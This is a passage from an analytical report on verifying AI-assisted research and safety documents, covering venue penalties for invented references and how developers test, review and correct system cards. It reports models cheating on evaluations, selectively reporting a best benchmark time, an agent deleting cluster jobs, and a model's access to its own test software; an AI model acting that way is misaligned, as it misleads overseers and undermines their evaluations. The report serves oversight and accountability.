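Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show whether a claim is true. It would flag an accurate sentence that a model had polished and miss an invented number in a sentence that a person wrote. The 2015 review and the statcheck study both found many false or inconsistent claims in papers that people wrote without chatbots, while FabScore classified only 0.4% of the claims in the AI-written FARS papers as fabricated.

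### What each check requires

| Fault | Check | What the reader needs | What the text alone cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or corrupted reference | Look up the work and compare its details | A full reference and access to databases | Whether a plausible entry matches a real work |
| Unsupported citation | Compare the claim with the cited passage | The full text of the source | Whether the source supports the claim |
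| Fabricated result | Trace the number to a test run, or repeat the test | Code, settings and raw results | An invented number that is arithmetically possible |
| Honest error in a number | Compare it with the records, or check the arithmetic | Test records, or the number of items and runs and the scoring rule | A wrong number that fits the other figures |
| Misattributed number | Trace the number to the model and test it came from | Records that label every run | A real result under the wrong name |
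| Method that differs from its description | Compare the description with the code | The code and settings for that test | A consistent account of an experiment that nobody ran |
| Selective reporting | Compare the document with a list of all tests | A complete record of the tests and their results | A test that the document never mentions |
| Overconfident conclusion | Compare the conclusion with the evidence | The test setup, its known weaknesses and sample outputs | A weakness that the developer does not disclose |

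## What conferences, preprint servers, publishers and clients require of authors

Most academic venues let authors use language models but hold the authors responsible for anything the models get wrong. They enforce this mainly by requiring authors to disclose AI use, penalizing authors for errors whatever the cause, and screening submissions with software before acceptance. Many venues combine these methods. So far, most enforcement concerns references and AI-written prose, and very little concerns results.

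### The rules in late 2026

The preprint archive arXiv can suspend authors for a year over a single paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty on X in May 2026. He cited an existing rule that each author "takes full responsibility" for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Invented references count as such evidence, and so do comments a model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Such a comment is one of the few signs of a fabricated result that a reader can see without the test records.

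After the year ends, authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them. In some cases, arXiv will at first accept only peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have submitted three such papers. The original announcement was stricter. According to a summary by Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, it required peer review for every later submission.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for research on language processing, has more detailed rules. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) allows authors to use models to polish their prose, search the literature, write routine text about existing ideas and suggest new ideas. Authors don't have to disclose using models for proofreading or predictive typing. The society's shared review system, ACL Rolling Review, lists "hallucitations" (hallucinated citations) among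 the common reasons for desk rejection, in which the organizers turn a paper down instead of leaving the decision to peer reviewers.

EMNLP, one of the society's conferences, set an exact threshold in 2026 for rejecting papers over faulty references. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a Chinese-language post by a company that sells writing software, summarizes the organizers' statement. A paper was rejected if at least one cited title did not exist, or if at least three references had half or more of their authors wrong.

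ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper for its 2027 conference to include a section on AI use. Authors must say whether models helped with tasks such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments or interpreting results. The policy only recommends disclosure for finding literature, drafting text and formatting references. These tasks are among the most likely to introduce an invented reference, and the errors in Deloitte's report came from formatting citations. An author could use a model for them and comply fully without telling reviewers.

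The main track of NeurIPS (2026) allows any tool, and authors have to describe their use of models only if it is an important or unusual part of their method. The conference is much stricter about position papers, which argue for a view. Humans must write these and may use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes.

Journal publishers leave more to the editor's judgment. Most require authors to disclose some uses of AI, but they differ on which ones. Naddaf and Quill asked several publishers how they handle submissions with invented references. Springer Nature said it withdraws the submission. Sage and Taylor & Francis may instead ask for a revision if the error doesn't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Individual editors can be stricter than their publisher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal at Taylor & Francis, rejected a quarter of about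 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references, and she bars the authors from resubmitting the work.

| Venue | AI use in writing | Required disclosure | What counts as a breach | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Allowed | Not part of the suspension rule | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | Software, moderators and readers | One-year suspension |
| EMNLP 2026 | Allowed, but not for whole papers | Checklist and acknowledgments | One nonexistent title, or three badly wrong author lists | Software, then senior committee members | Desk rejection and possible exclusion |
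| ICLR 2027 | Allowed | A section in every paper | A substantial falsehood, plagiarism or misrepresentation | In 2026, software and then at least three people | Possible desk rejection |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Allowed | Only for important or unusual methods | Includes hallucinated citations | Authors must check; reviewers can flag ethics problems | For ethics breaches, up to loss of publication |
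| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Copy-editing only | Statement at submission | Largely AI-written text | AI-text detector and organizers | Desk rejection |
| Large journal publishers | Varies, with human oversight | Usually, but details vary | Includes invented references | Editors, often with software | Revision, rejection, correction or retraction |

### Disclosure

A good disclosure helps reviewers decide where to look for errors. ICLR's sample statement includes a place for authors to explain how they checked the model's work, for example by having two people test the code. This is more useful than disclosing only that they used ChatGPT.

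Authors can lie about using AI or forget to disclose it, so some journals ask for evidence. Under one policy, quoted in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, editors can request the prompts and outputs, and the journal may reject or retract a paper if its authors cannot supply the output.

NeurIPS required everyone who submitted a position paper to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the copy-editing rule. The organizers then ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and reports the share it classifies as AI-generated. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and asked for proof that another 123 complied with the rule. NeurIPS concluded that "relying on author declarations is insufficient".

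The organizers did give authors some reason to be honest. They rejected 22 papers that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. They would not have rejected a paper for that score alone if its authors had admitted using AI.

They rejected another 77 papers solely because they scored at least 90%, normally with no appeal. This conflicts with the advice of Reiter (2026), who edits the ACL's journal TACL. In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter calls it bad practice to reject a paper as machine-written only because a detector such as Pangram flagged it.

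NeurIPS had some evidence that false accusations would be rare. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more on Pangram's detector. But that test used Pangram's standard passages of 250 to 350 words, and the organizers later switched to passages of about 100 words. They tested only ten samples of permitted uses, such as light editing. The detector was less reliable at catching machine-written papers. When the organizers had ChatGPT write ten complete papers, three scored below the 90% threshold.

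The proof that NeurIPS requested from the other 123 groups is more promising. Authors had to supply a version history with the draft before AI editing, the draft just after it and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. A company could keep the same kind of history for a safety document. If a test score first appeared in the AI-edited draft, a reviewer would know to look for it in the test records.

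### Liability

Under a liability rule, a venue doesn't need to prove that an author used AI. The program chairs of ACL's 2026 conference, for example, treated nonexistent references as a breach "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". The rule also makes the people who chose the sources responsible for checking them, which they can usually do more easily than anyone else.

The main problem is that the penalty also falls on co-authors who had nothing to do with the error. EMNLP's 258 rejections affected 1,166 authors. A statistician who had never seen the reference list could lose a publication because a colleague didn't check it. arXiv makes an exception for teams of thousands and asks the collaboration to identify the person responsible. Smaller teams don't get this exception, although arXiv does not hold people responsible if someone listed them as authors without their consent.

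Enforcement is also difficult. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The audit by Zhao and colleagues found that moderators had been letting most invented references through. A severe penalty may deter people less than a mild one if it is enforced much less often.

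### Should one invented reference sink a sound paper?

After GPTZero found invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, the conference's board said that the content of those papers was "not necessarily invalidated". In its statement, quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), the board offered the innocent explanation that an author may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

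In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues that many references serve little purpose. He says long reference lists used to show that an author knew the literature, but no longer do because anyone can generate one. He points out that Einstein's 31-page paper on special relativity has no references. He would rather venues ask for fewer references, each relevant to a claim, than police long lists.

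The ACL chairs argue that a citation is a formal claim about how two works are related, so inventing one damages the whole document. They also worry about the wider literature, because other authors may copy the false reference. Reiter calls fabricated citations "completely unacceptable" and a violation of research integrity. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who investigates fabricated papers, told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with hallucinated citations is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts".

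The formatting excuse is reasonable if a reader can still find the work. The blog post that quotes the NeurIPS board suggests testing whether an average reader could identify the cited paper in a reasonable amount of time. If not, the reader has lost the evidence, whatever the author had in mind. EMNLP makes a similar distinction in its threshold, treating a nonexistent title more severely than a wrong list of authors.

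Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, propose treating nonexistent references as misconduct when the references serve as data, as they do in a literature review. Inventing a paper in a review of 40 studies is close to inventing a patient in a clinical trial, whereas a made-up reference in the background section of an experimental study may not affect the results.

Rejecting a submission for one confirmed invented reference seems fair, because the authors can fix the paper and resubmit it. The ACL later ruled that its rejected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process, so the authors lost time and a place at the conference but not the research. A one-year suspension for one invented reference is harder to defend unless there are other signs that nobody read the paper.

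A publisher's response to a faulty reference in published work can depend on what else is wrong. The *International Dental Journal* corrected an article that had cited a garbled version of one of Cabanac's preprints. A co-author said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. Springer Nature could not verify 25 of the 46 references in a machine learning book that Tay cites, so it no longer trusted the rest of the book and retracted it.

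### Automatic screening

ICLR screened the references in all its 2026 submissions. According to the conference's retrospective (ICLR, 2026), software extracted the references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. It raised many false flags, for instance when authors had translated a paper's title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, checked the flags first. The program chairs then checked every flag, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. Authors could appeal a rejection. The process is a sensible response to reference checkers' high false-flag rates, but it takes a lot of work.

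Peer reviewers caught many nonexistent references in submissions to the ACL's 2026 conference. After accepting papers, the organizers ran software on the final versions and found more than 100 that cited nonexistent literature. They confirmed the flags by hand and rejected those papers, though they knew the screening had come so late that some authors had already made travel plans. EMNLP and EACL, another ACL conference, have since arranged for GPTZero to check the references in every submission.

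Screening may also become less informative if authors run a free checker before submitting and replace any references it flags. This would improve the reference list, but a clean list would no longer suggest that they had been careful with the rest of the paper. Sigurðsson says that a lack of tools is less of a problem for arXiv than the work of testing and installing them, because they soon go out of date.

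Spinellis suggests making references easier to check. Each paper would include machine-readable citation details from the agencies that register DOIs. The venue's software would compare those details with the official records, and people would check only the references without a DOI. This would work well for journal articles but less well for system cards, which often cite blog posts and company reports.

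Authors can also use search tools that prevent most invented references. Tay describes a common design in which the software retrieves real records and labels them, the model cites only those labels, and ordinary code rejects any label outside the retrieved set. In an informal test of 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, Tay found none that were invented. These tools can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

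These reference checks don't cover results. The ACL's ethics policy treats made-up data and misleading omissions as serious breaches, but finding them requires code and records. If venues mostly penalize errors that software can find, authors have the strongest reason to correct their references, even when a wrong number would do more harm.

### Published sanctions and their effect

| Venue | Papers rejected | Reason |
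|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | More than 100, all previously accepted | Nonexistent references |
| EMNLP 2026 | 258 | Nonexistent references or badly wrong author lists |
| ICLR 2026 | 779 | All procedural and content violations, including invented references |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | 178, with proof requested for 123 more | Text that appeared largely AI-written |
| ICML 2026 | 497 | An author broke the AI rules while reviewing other papers |

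ICLR has not said how many of its 779 rejections were for invented references. The 497 papers rejected at ICML may have had no faults. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organizers rejected them because 398 reviewers had broken rules on using language models in their reviews. The reviewers had explicitly agreed to those rules, which is further evidence that a promise is a weak safeguard.

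The counts show that venues are willing to enforce their rules, but not that the rules deter anyone. EMNLP warned in its *Call for Main Conference Papers* that hallucinated citations could make everyone on a paper ineligible for both the 2026 and 2027 conferences. It still found 258 offending papers, though there might have been more without the warning. The actual penalty was milder than the warning, as authors were only barred from resubmitting the rejected papers to EMNLP 2026, and the organizers recommended further limits in 2027 only for the 35 people with several rejected papers.

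The share of papers in biomedical journals with fabricated references kept rising into early 2026, according to the *Lancet* audit. Disclosure rules, already common by then, did not stop the increase, though they may have slowed it. The toughest penalties are too recent for the audit to have measured their effect. ICLR will announce decisions under its new disclosure policy on December 9, 2026.

### Clients and companies' own reports

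Unlike a conference, a client can withhold payment, set terms before the work starts and ask for the files behind a finding. But a contract that requires consultants to get approval for AI use still relies on them to disclose that use, as any other disclosure rule does. Deloitte, for example, used AI on its citations without the approval of Australia's employment department.

The Australian case suggests that clients should treat checking as part of the work they are paying for. They could ask for the data behind every important figure and a copy of every cited source with the relevant passage marked. A consultant who had used the sources properly could supply most of this with little extra work. The client could then check a random sample before paying the final instalment.

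Reports that companies publish on their own websites don't go through any of these checks. No client could reject KPMG's report on AI agents, and no journal could retract it. AI developers publish their system cards the same way. If a developer also posts a report on arXiv, arXiv's rules apply to that copy, but a suspension from arXiv would not remove the report from the company's website or delay the model's release. Unless a law or an agreement with an outside reviewer requires more, the developer decides who checks the report before publication and whether to correct it afterwards.

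## How AI developers write, check and correct their safety documents

Before a safety result appears in a system card, someone has to run the test, grade the answers, collect the figures, write the text, review it and decide what to leave out. Developers now use their own models in several of these steps. Much of the public information comes from Anthropic, which describes parts of its process and lists corrections at the front of its documents. Most of the documented errors are therefore Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that it makes more mistakes than its competitors.

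### Running and grading the tests

The harness can greatly change a score. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. The foundation that created the test obtained both scores. OpenAI's launch post gave 99.99%.

Harnesses also affect comparisons between companies. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with a harness called Terminus-2 and 64.7% with OpenAI's own harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with Terminus-2. Claude's lead was 7.9 points when both models used Terminus-2, but 0.7 points when GPT-5.2-Codex used OpenAI's harness. Anthropic put the smaller lead in its summary table.

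Models now help maintain the software used to test them. In its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model "extensively" to debug the software that was testing it, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence its own assessment, and that hurried staff might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

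Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals. The second argument is partly circular, because the model had helped repair some of the tests used to look for them. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's software.

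An ordinary bug is a more likely problem than sabotage. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even when they could handle a million. It reran the affected tests on Opus 4.6, updated the scores and concluded that its earlier risk decisions still stood. Its explanation does not specify whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code.

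Models also do much of the grading. In May 2025, Anthropic used an automatic grader to judge Claude Opus 4's answers to tens of thousands of harmful requests. In October 2026, according to Anthropic, another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5. People could not read that much material for every release. But a grader from the same family as the tested model may have the same blind spots, so both could fail to recognize a harmful answer.

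In the AI research tests for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used software to check every transcript for cheating and other problems, and people reviewed every top-scoring attempt. The model had found two new ways to cheat. It moved work outside the timed part of a program, and it trained a forecasting model on the data that the grader would use to test it. Anthropic left those attempts out of the final scores.

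AI screening also supports an important claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to Claude. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors wrote in about 133 million exchanges. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

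People read the 92 transcripts that Sonnet flagged. The conclusion about the rest depends on how often Sonnet misses harmful content. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give some idea of that, but the sample would have to be very large to catch rare misses.

### Collecting the figures

According to Forlini, different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and report them to a central team for publication. At each handover, someone could miscopy a number or leave out the conditions that go with it.

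A single model can also have several correct scores on the same test. Anthropic tested multiple snapshots of Opus 4.6, saved at different points in its training. The system card mostly gives results for the final version, but many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Using the highest score is a cautious way to judge risk, but mixing versions makes it easy for a human or AI writer to attach a score to the wrong one.

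Differences in test settings create similar problems. The Opus 4.6 card gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, another reasoning test, as 68.8% in the summary table and 69.17% in the text. Both may be right, since the table reports results at "max" effort and the text reports results at "high" effort. A reader who noticed only the two numbers could easily mistake the difference for an error.

Survey counts can depend on an unwritten step, such as following up with respondents. None of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, while one of 18 thought that Mythos Preview already could. Anthropic suspected that talking to the respondents would have lowered the Mythos Preview count, as it had for the previous release, but didn't do so this time. The change from zero to one is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models.

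An AI search contributed to a more serious gap in 2026, when Anthropic reviewed old cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had unintended internet access. Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose incidents quickly, it relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the set, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

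This is the clearest public link between AI assistance and a fault in a leading developer's safety disclosures. The fault was an omission, and nothing suggests that the AI invented anything. Anthropic has not blamed the agent itself, and the cause could have been the agent's instructions or the files it received. An agent that returns three real incidents gives no obvious sign of a fourth, so the people who checked its findings could have confirmed all three and still missed the fourth.

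### Who writes the text

Neither Anthropic nor, it seems, any other leading developer has said publicly how much of its system cards a model drafts overall, but Anthropic has disclosed some specific uses. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gives examples of the model's failures at research work and notes that Claude found them and wrote the summaries, which people then vetted. For another section, Mythos Preview read what employees had written about it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and described its own habits. Anthropic summarized these descriptions and warned readers that the model tends to tell "overly crisp stories".

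The examples of failures illustrate Anthropic's main reason for deciding that the model could not replace its researchers. They also show what can go wrong when Claude does technical writing. In one, the model wrote a tutorial about making software run faster on a particular kind of chip. The user asked for fact-checking twice and still found errors, including a programming function that the model had invented. The model also reported that a training run was 100% complete, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

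In another example, Claude had to make a program run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more trials, mostly with identical code, and recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as its "new best". It gave a typical time of about 7.58 in its own notes. Putting the best time in a report without mentioning the other trials would have been selective reporting.

Nothing suggests that any of these errors reached a published safety document. Users caught the mistakes in the tutorial, and the examples come from several development versions of the model. But someone reviewing a draft system card would have to catch the same kinds of mistakes, often without having watched the model work.

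Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 largely reuses the Opus 4.5 card's descriptions of tests that were already used on that model. Reusing an accurate description is safer than having a model write a new one, but the description can go out of date if the test changes.

Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web, so it may well draft much of Anthropic's prose too. That is only an inference, and the style of the finished documents can't confirm it or rule it out.

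### Internal review and redaction

For Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and summarized their findings in an internal report. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team then criticized the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive used both documents to decide which safeguards the model needed.

This kind of review works well for checking whether the evidence supports a decision. It is less likely to catch a wrong number in the system card, a separate and much longer document. For instance, the most serious numerical error in the Opus 4 card was in a chapter on cheating in coding tasks, while the review mainly concerned the chapter on catastrophic risks.

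Redaction is another problem because readers can't judge text they can't see. Anthropic (2025) said it removed passages from its pilot risk report that could have helped people misuse a model, or that would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It showed the full text to its Stress-Testing Team and to METR and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. It also edited the report after completing the main draft for review, partly in response to the comments.

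A developer can remove dangerous details from a safety document without misleading readers. The redaction becomes selective reporting if the missing passage would have changed their view of the risk, and only someone who has read the full text can check that. In August 2026, Anthropic assigned part of this checking to Claude.

### Claude's review of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic had tried something similar in April, when it gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter of the Opus 4.7 system card. The model could read most internal Slack channels and direct other AI agents to investigate particular points, according to rentierdigital.xyz. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Mythos Preview found that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models, and had not resolved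 some questions about how Opus 4.7 behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic broadly agreed and printed the review in the card.

The newer Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of Anthropic's August risk report in 24 minutes. Anthropic gave the model access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code, The Next Web reports. The company asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew, left anything out or redacted too much.

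Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms.

1. One part of the text was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
2. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly. Some test material had leaked into the training data.
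3. Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the alignment of its models. Claude argued that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

The leak matters because a model that has seen a test during training may do well on it without behaving equally well elsewhere.

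Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk level had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It published the report anyway, along with the review.

The review helps find omissions but gives little assurance that none remain. The third criticism is the best evidence of its value, because an outsider could see that Anthropic had redacted something but not that the missing incident was unusually informative. Anthropic also had no obvious commercial reason to publish the remark about the dispute among its senior staff.

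Outsiders can raise some of the same concerns as Claude, which could search the company's files for its review. Simula objected to the reassuring headline in the Mythos 5 card, a complaint much like Claude's first criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* questions how far the alignment tests can be trusted when the people training a model know what the tests will measure, and notes that Claude's review raises this concern too. The overlap makes this concern more credible, but it also means that this part of Claude's review added less.

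The 24 minutes matter less than they seem to. No person could read a 186-page report and check it against a company's internal records in that time, but a model reads much faster. It would be more useful to know which records Claude opened and which claims it compared with them.

A bigger problem is that the reviewer is not independent. Anthropic trained it, chose the question, controlled its access and decided whether to publish the answer. Declaring this conflict does not remove it, and the resulting bias could produce routine criticism as well as flattery. A model that has learned to sound candid might offer a few moderate criticisms of almost any draft, so readers would learn little from seeing three. If Claude models also graded many of the tests, the reviewer might accept the graders' mistakes because it would have made the same ones.

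Anthropic could measure some of this by planting faults in a draft, such as a wrong score, a missing incident and an exaggerated conclusion, and counting how many the reviewer finds. It could also run the reviewer on a draft that people had already checked thoroughly, to see whether the reviewer criticizes it just as much.

An internal reviewer also can't check what the company failed to record. The same risk report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's use of AI or the other agents involved, and learned of the problem only because of the deletions. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but admits it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Claude could have confirmed that the report described Anthropic's belief accurately,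 but not that the belief was true.

Finally, a reviewer has limited influence if the developer can agree with its criticisms and publish without fixing the text. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so for this one.

### Corrections and changed figures

Developers have corrected or changed many published claims, and the table below lists eight of the best-documented cases. No public evidence shows that AI drafting caused any of them.

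| Document | First version | Later version | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 system card | Model cheated in 5% of cases despite instructions | 19% | Honest error |
| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | 83.97% on BrowseComp | 83.73% | Honest error in grading |
| Mythos Preview system card | Quotation from Mythos Preview | Removed, because it came from Opus 4.6 | Honest error (misattribution) |
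| Mythos Preview risk update | Red-teaming of a monitoring system | Red-teaming of one key component | Overstated evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.8 system card | Test with a limit of 1 million tokens | Unlimited tokens | Honest error about the method |
| February 2026 risk report | "Very low" risk from biological and chemical weapons | "Low" | Overconfident conclusion |
| GPT-6 Astra launch post | Hallucination rate of 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again | Unclear |
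| Llama 4 launch results | Scores for the public model | Allegedly scores for an internal version | Disputed |

The Opus 4 error affected a safety conclusion. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that had no honest solution, for example because a test contained a hidden bug. A model could admit this or cheat, perhaps by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. Anthropic then measured how much it helped to tell the models not to cheat. In May 2025, it reported that with this instruction, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and the smaller Sonnet 4 10%. The corrected figures are 19% and 7%, so Opus 4 cheated more often than Sonnet 4.

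Anthropic first published the right numbers on August 5, in a document about the next model, and corrected the original card on September 2. The wrong numbers were in the card for more than three months. The card's footnote says the original number was wrong but doesn't explain how the error happened.

The text under the corrected table still gives the old conclusions. It says that Opus 4 performed best with the instruction and "may be more steerable" than Sonnet 4. It also says that the instruction reduced cheating by more than nine times for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. Both models cheated 51% of the time without it, so the corrected reductions are:

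- Opus 4: 51 ÷ 19 ≈ 2.7 times
- Sonnet 4: 51 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.3 times

A customer choosing between the models could still get the wrong impression from the corrected card. The mistake is easy to make because someone who fixes a number also has to find every sentence that depended on it. A language model could help by rereading a long document after each change and flagging the sentences that no longer fit.

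Other errors had smaller effects. The day after releasing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed the misattributed quotation, fixed two wrong model names, and updated some findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report. A model did write the quotation, and anyone collecting outputs from several Claude models could have mixed them up. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected a single phrase about a test's settings. That change could still matter to anyone repeating the test, because a model with more room to work often scores higher.

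Anthropic corrected two of Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after using a better method to detect leaked answers. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, and some models find the answers to the test itself. In the best single-agent result, Anthropic found three more suspect answers and marked them wrong. In a test with several agents working together, it found 11. When it reran those questions with the leaked answers blocked, eight were still correct. Both scores therefore lost three correct answers and fell by 0.24 points. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent result, so some of the others may still be slightly too high.

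The original text of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview overstated how much of its monitoring system the company had red-teamed. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that the red-teaming had covered one key component, not the whole system. This error could matter more than many numerical errors would, because an attacker or a misaligned model might get around a part that nobody had tested.

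#### The two changes to Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's August report raised two risk ratings from "very low" to "low", but for different reasons. The change to the biological and chemical rating was a correction. The February rating was overconfident because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms where its filters were off. In August, it revised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February.

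The other change was to the rating for current misalignment risk, which Anthropic raised, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Because the change responded to new events, it does not necessarily mean that the February rating was wrong when Anthropic gave it. However, rud.is points out that all the incidents happened in an area where Anthropic was sampling only 0.2% of the activity, so it had limited grounds for confidence there. METR (2026) separately expected changes to the February report's section on automated research after reviewing it.

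#### OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and put it back online about two hours later with different figures. It said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the test results. Forlini compared archived copies of the page. Astra's listed hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% in a copy from 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again by the following evening. The listed rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

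Some changes to the mathematics scores made Astra's lead look larger. Astra stayed at 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, but the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Astra's lead grew from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then shrank to 14.6. Other changes favored Anthropic; for example, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score on a health test from 56.6% to 58.1%.

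OpenAI explained that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the test run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". One of the new figures did not meet that standard. OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, but then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

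Variation of a few points is a reasonable explanation for a small change in a score near 80%. It is less reassuring for a hallucination rate of 4.2%, because the uncertainty would be almost as large as the rate itself. The rates for two models also changed together and then returned to exactly their original values. This looks more like a switch between two sets of results than a typing error or an invented number, but OpenAI has not published the details needed to tell.

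Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card contained "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted the number of questions, which a reader would need to check the arithmetic.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on AI testing at the company Snorkel AI, said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because developers are still settling the model version and test settings. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. That would be an easy improvement. Anthropic already does this in its changelogs for some corrections, though it did not for the Opus 4 error. In OpenAI's case, readers learned about the changes from a journalist who had compared archived pages.

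#### Meta's Llama 4 scores

The dispute over Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, is more serious because it concerns whether the company misled people on purpose. Reports accused Meta of publishing results from an internal version of the model as if they came from the version it was releasing. Meta denied artificially boosting the scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

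If the accusation is correct, the scores could all be real measurements published under the wrong model's name. Whether that was an honest error, selective reporting or fraud would depend on what the people responsible knew and intended. It could have happened without a language model drafting any of the announcement. Test records that identify the exact version behind each score would show whether the scores came from the public model, but not why Meta published them.

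## Outside reviews, independent tests and legal duties

A reader can check some of a safety document without relying on the developer's word. An outside body may have read evidence the company keeps private, or a tester may have run the same benchmark on the same model. Regulators can demand records and fine a company for false statements. Outside review has revealed the most about risk reports so far, mainly because METR has been reviewing Anthropic's since 2025 and publishing its disagreements.

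### METR's first review

Anthropic's pilot risk report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft with the proposed redactions marked, and it soon added an internal critique of the draft. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the next two months.

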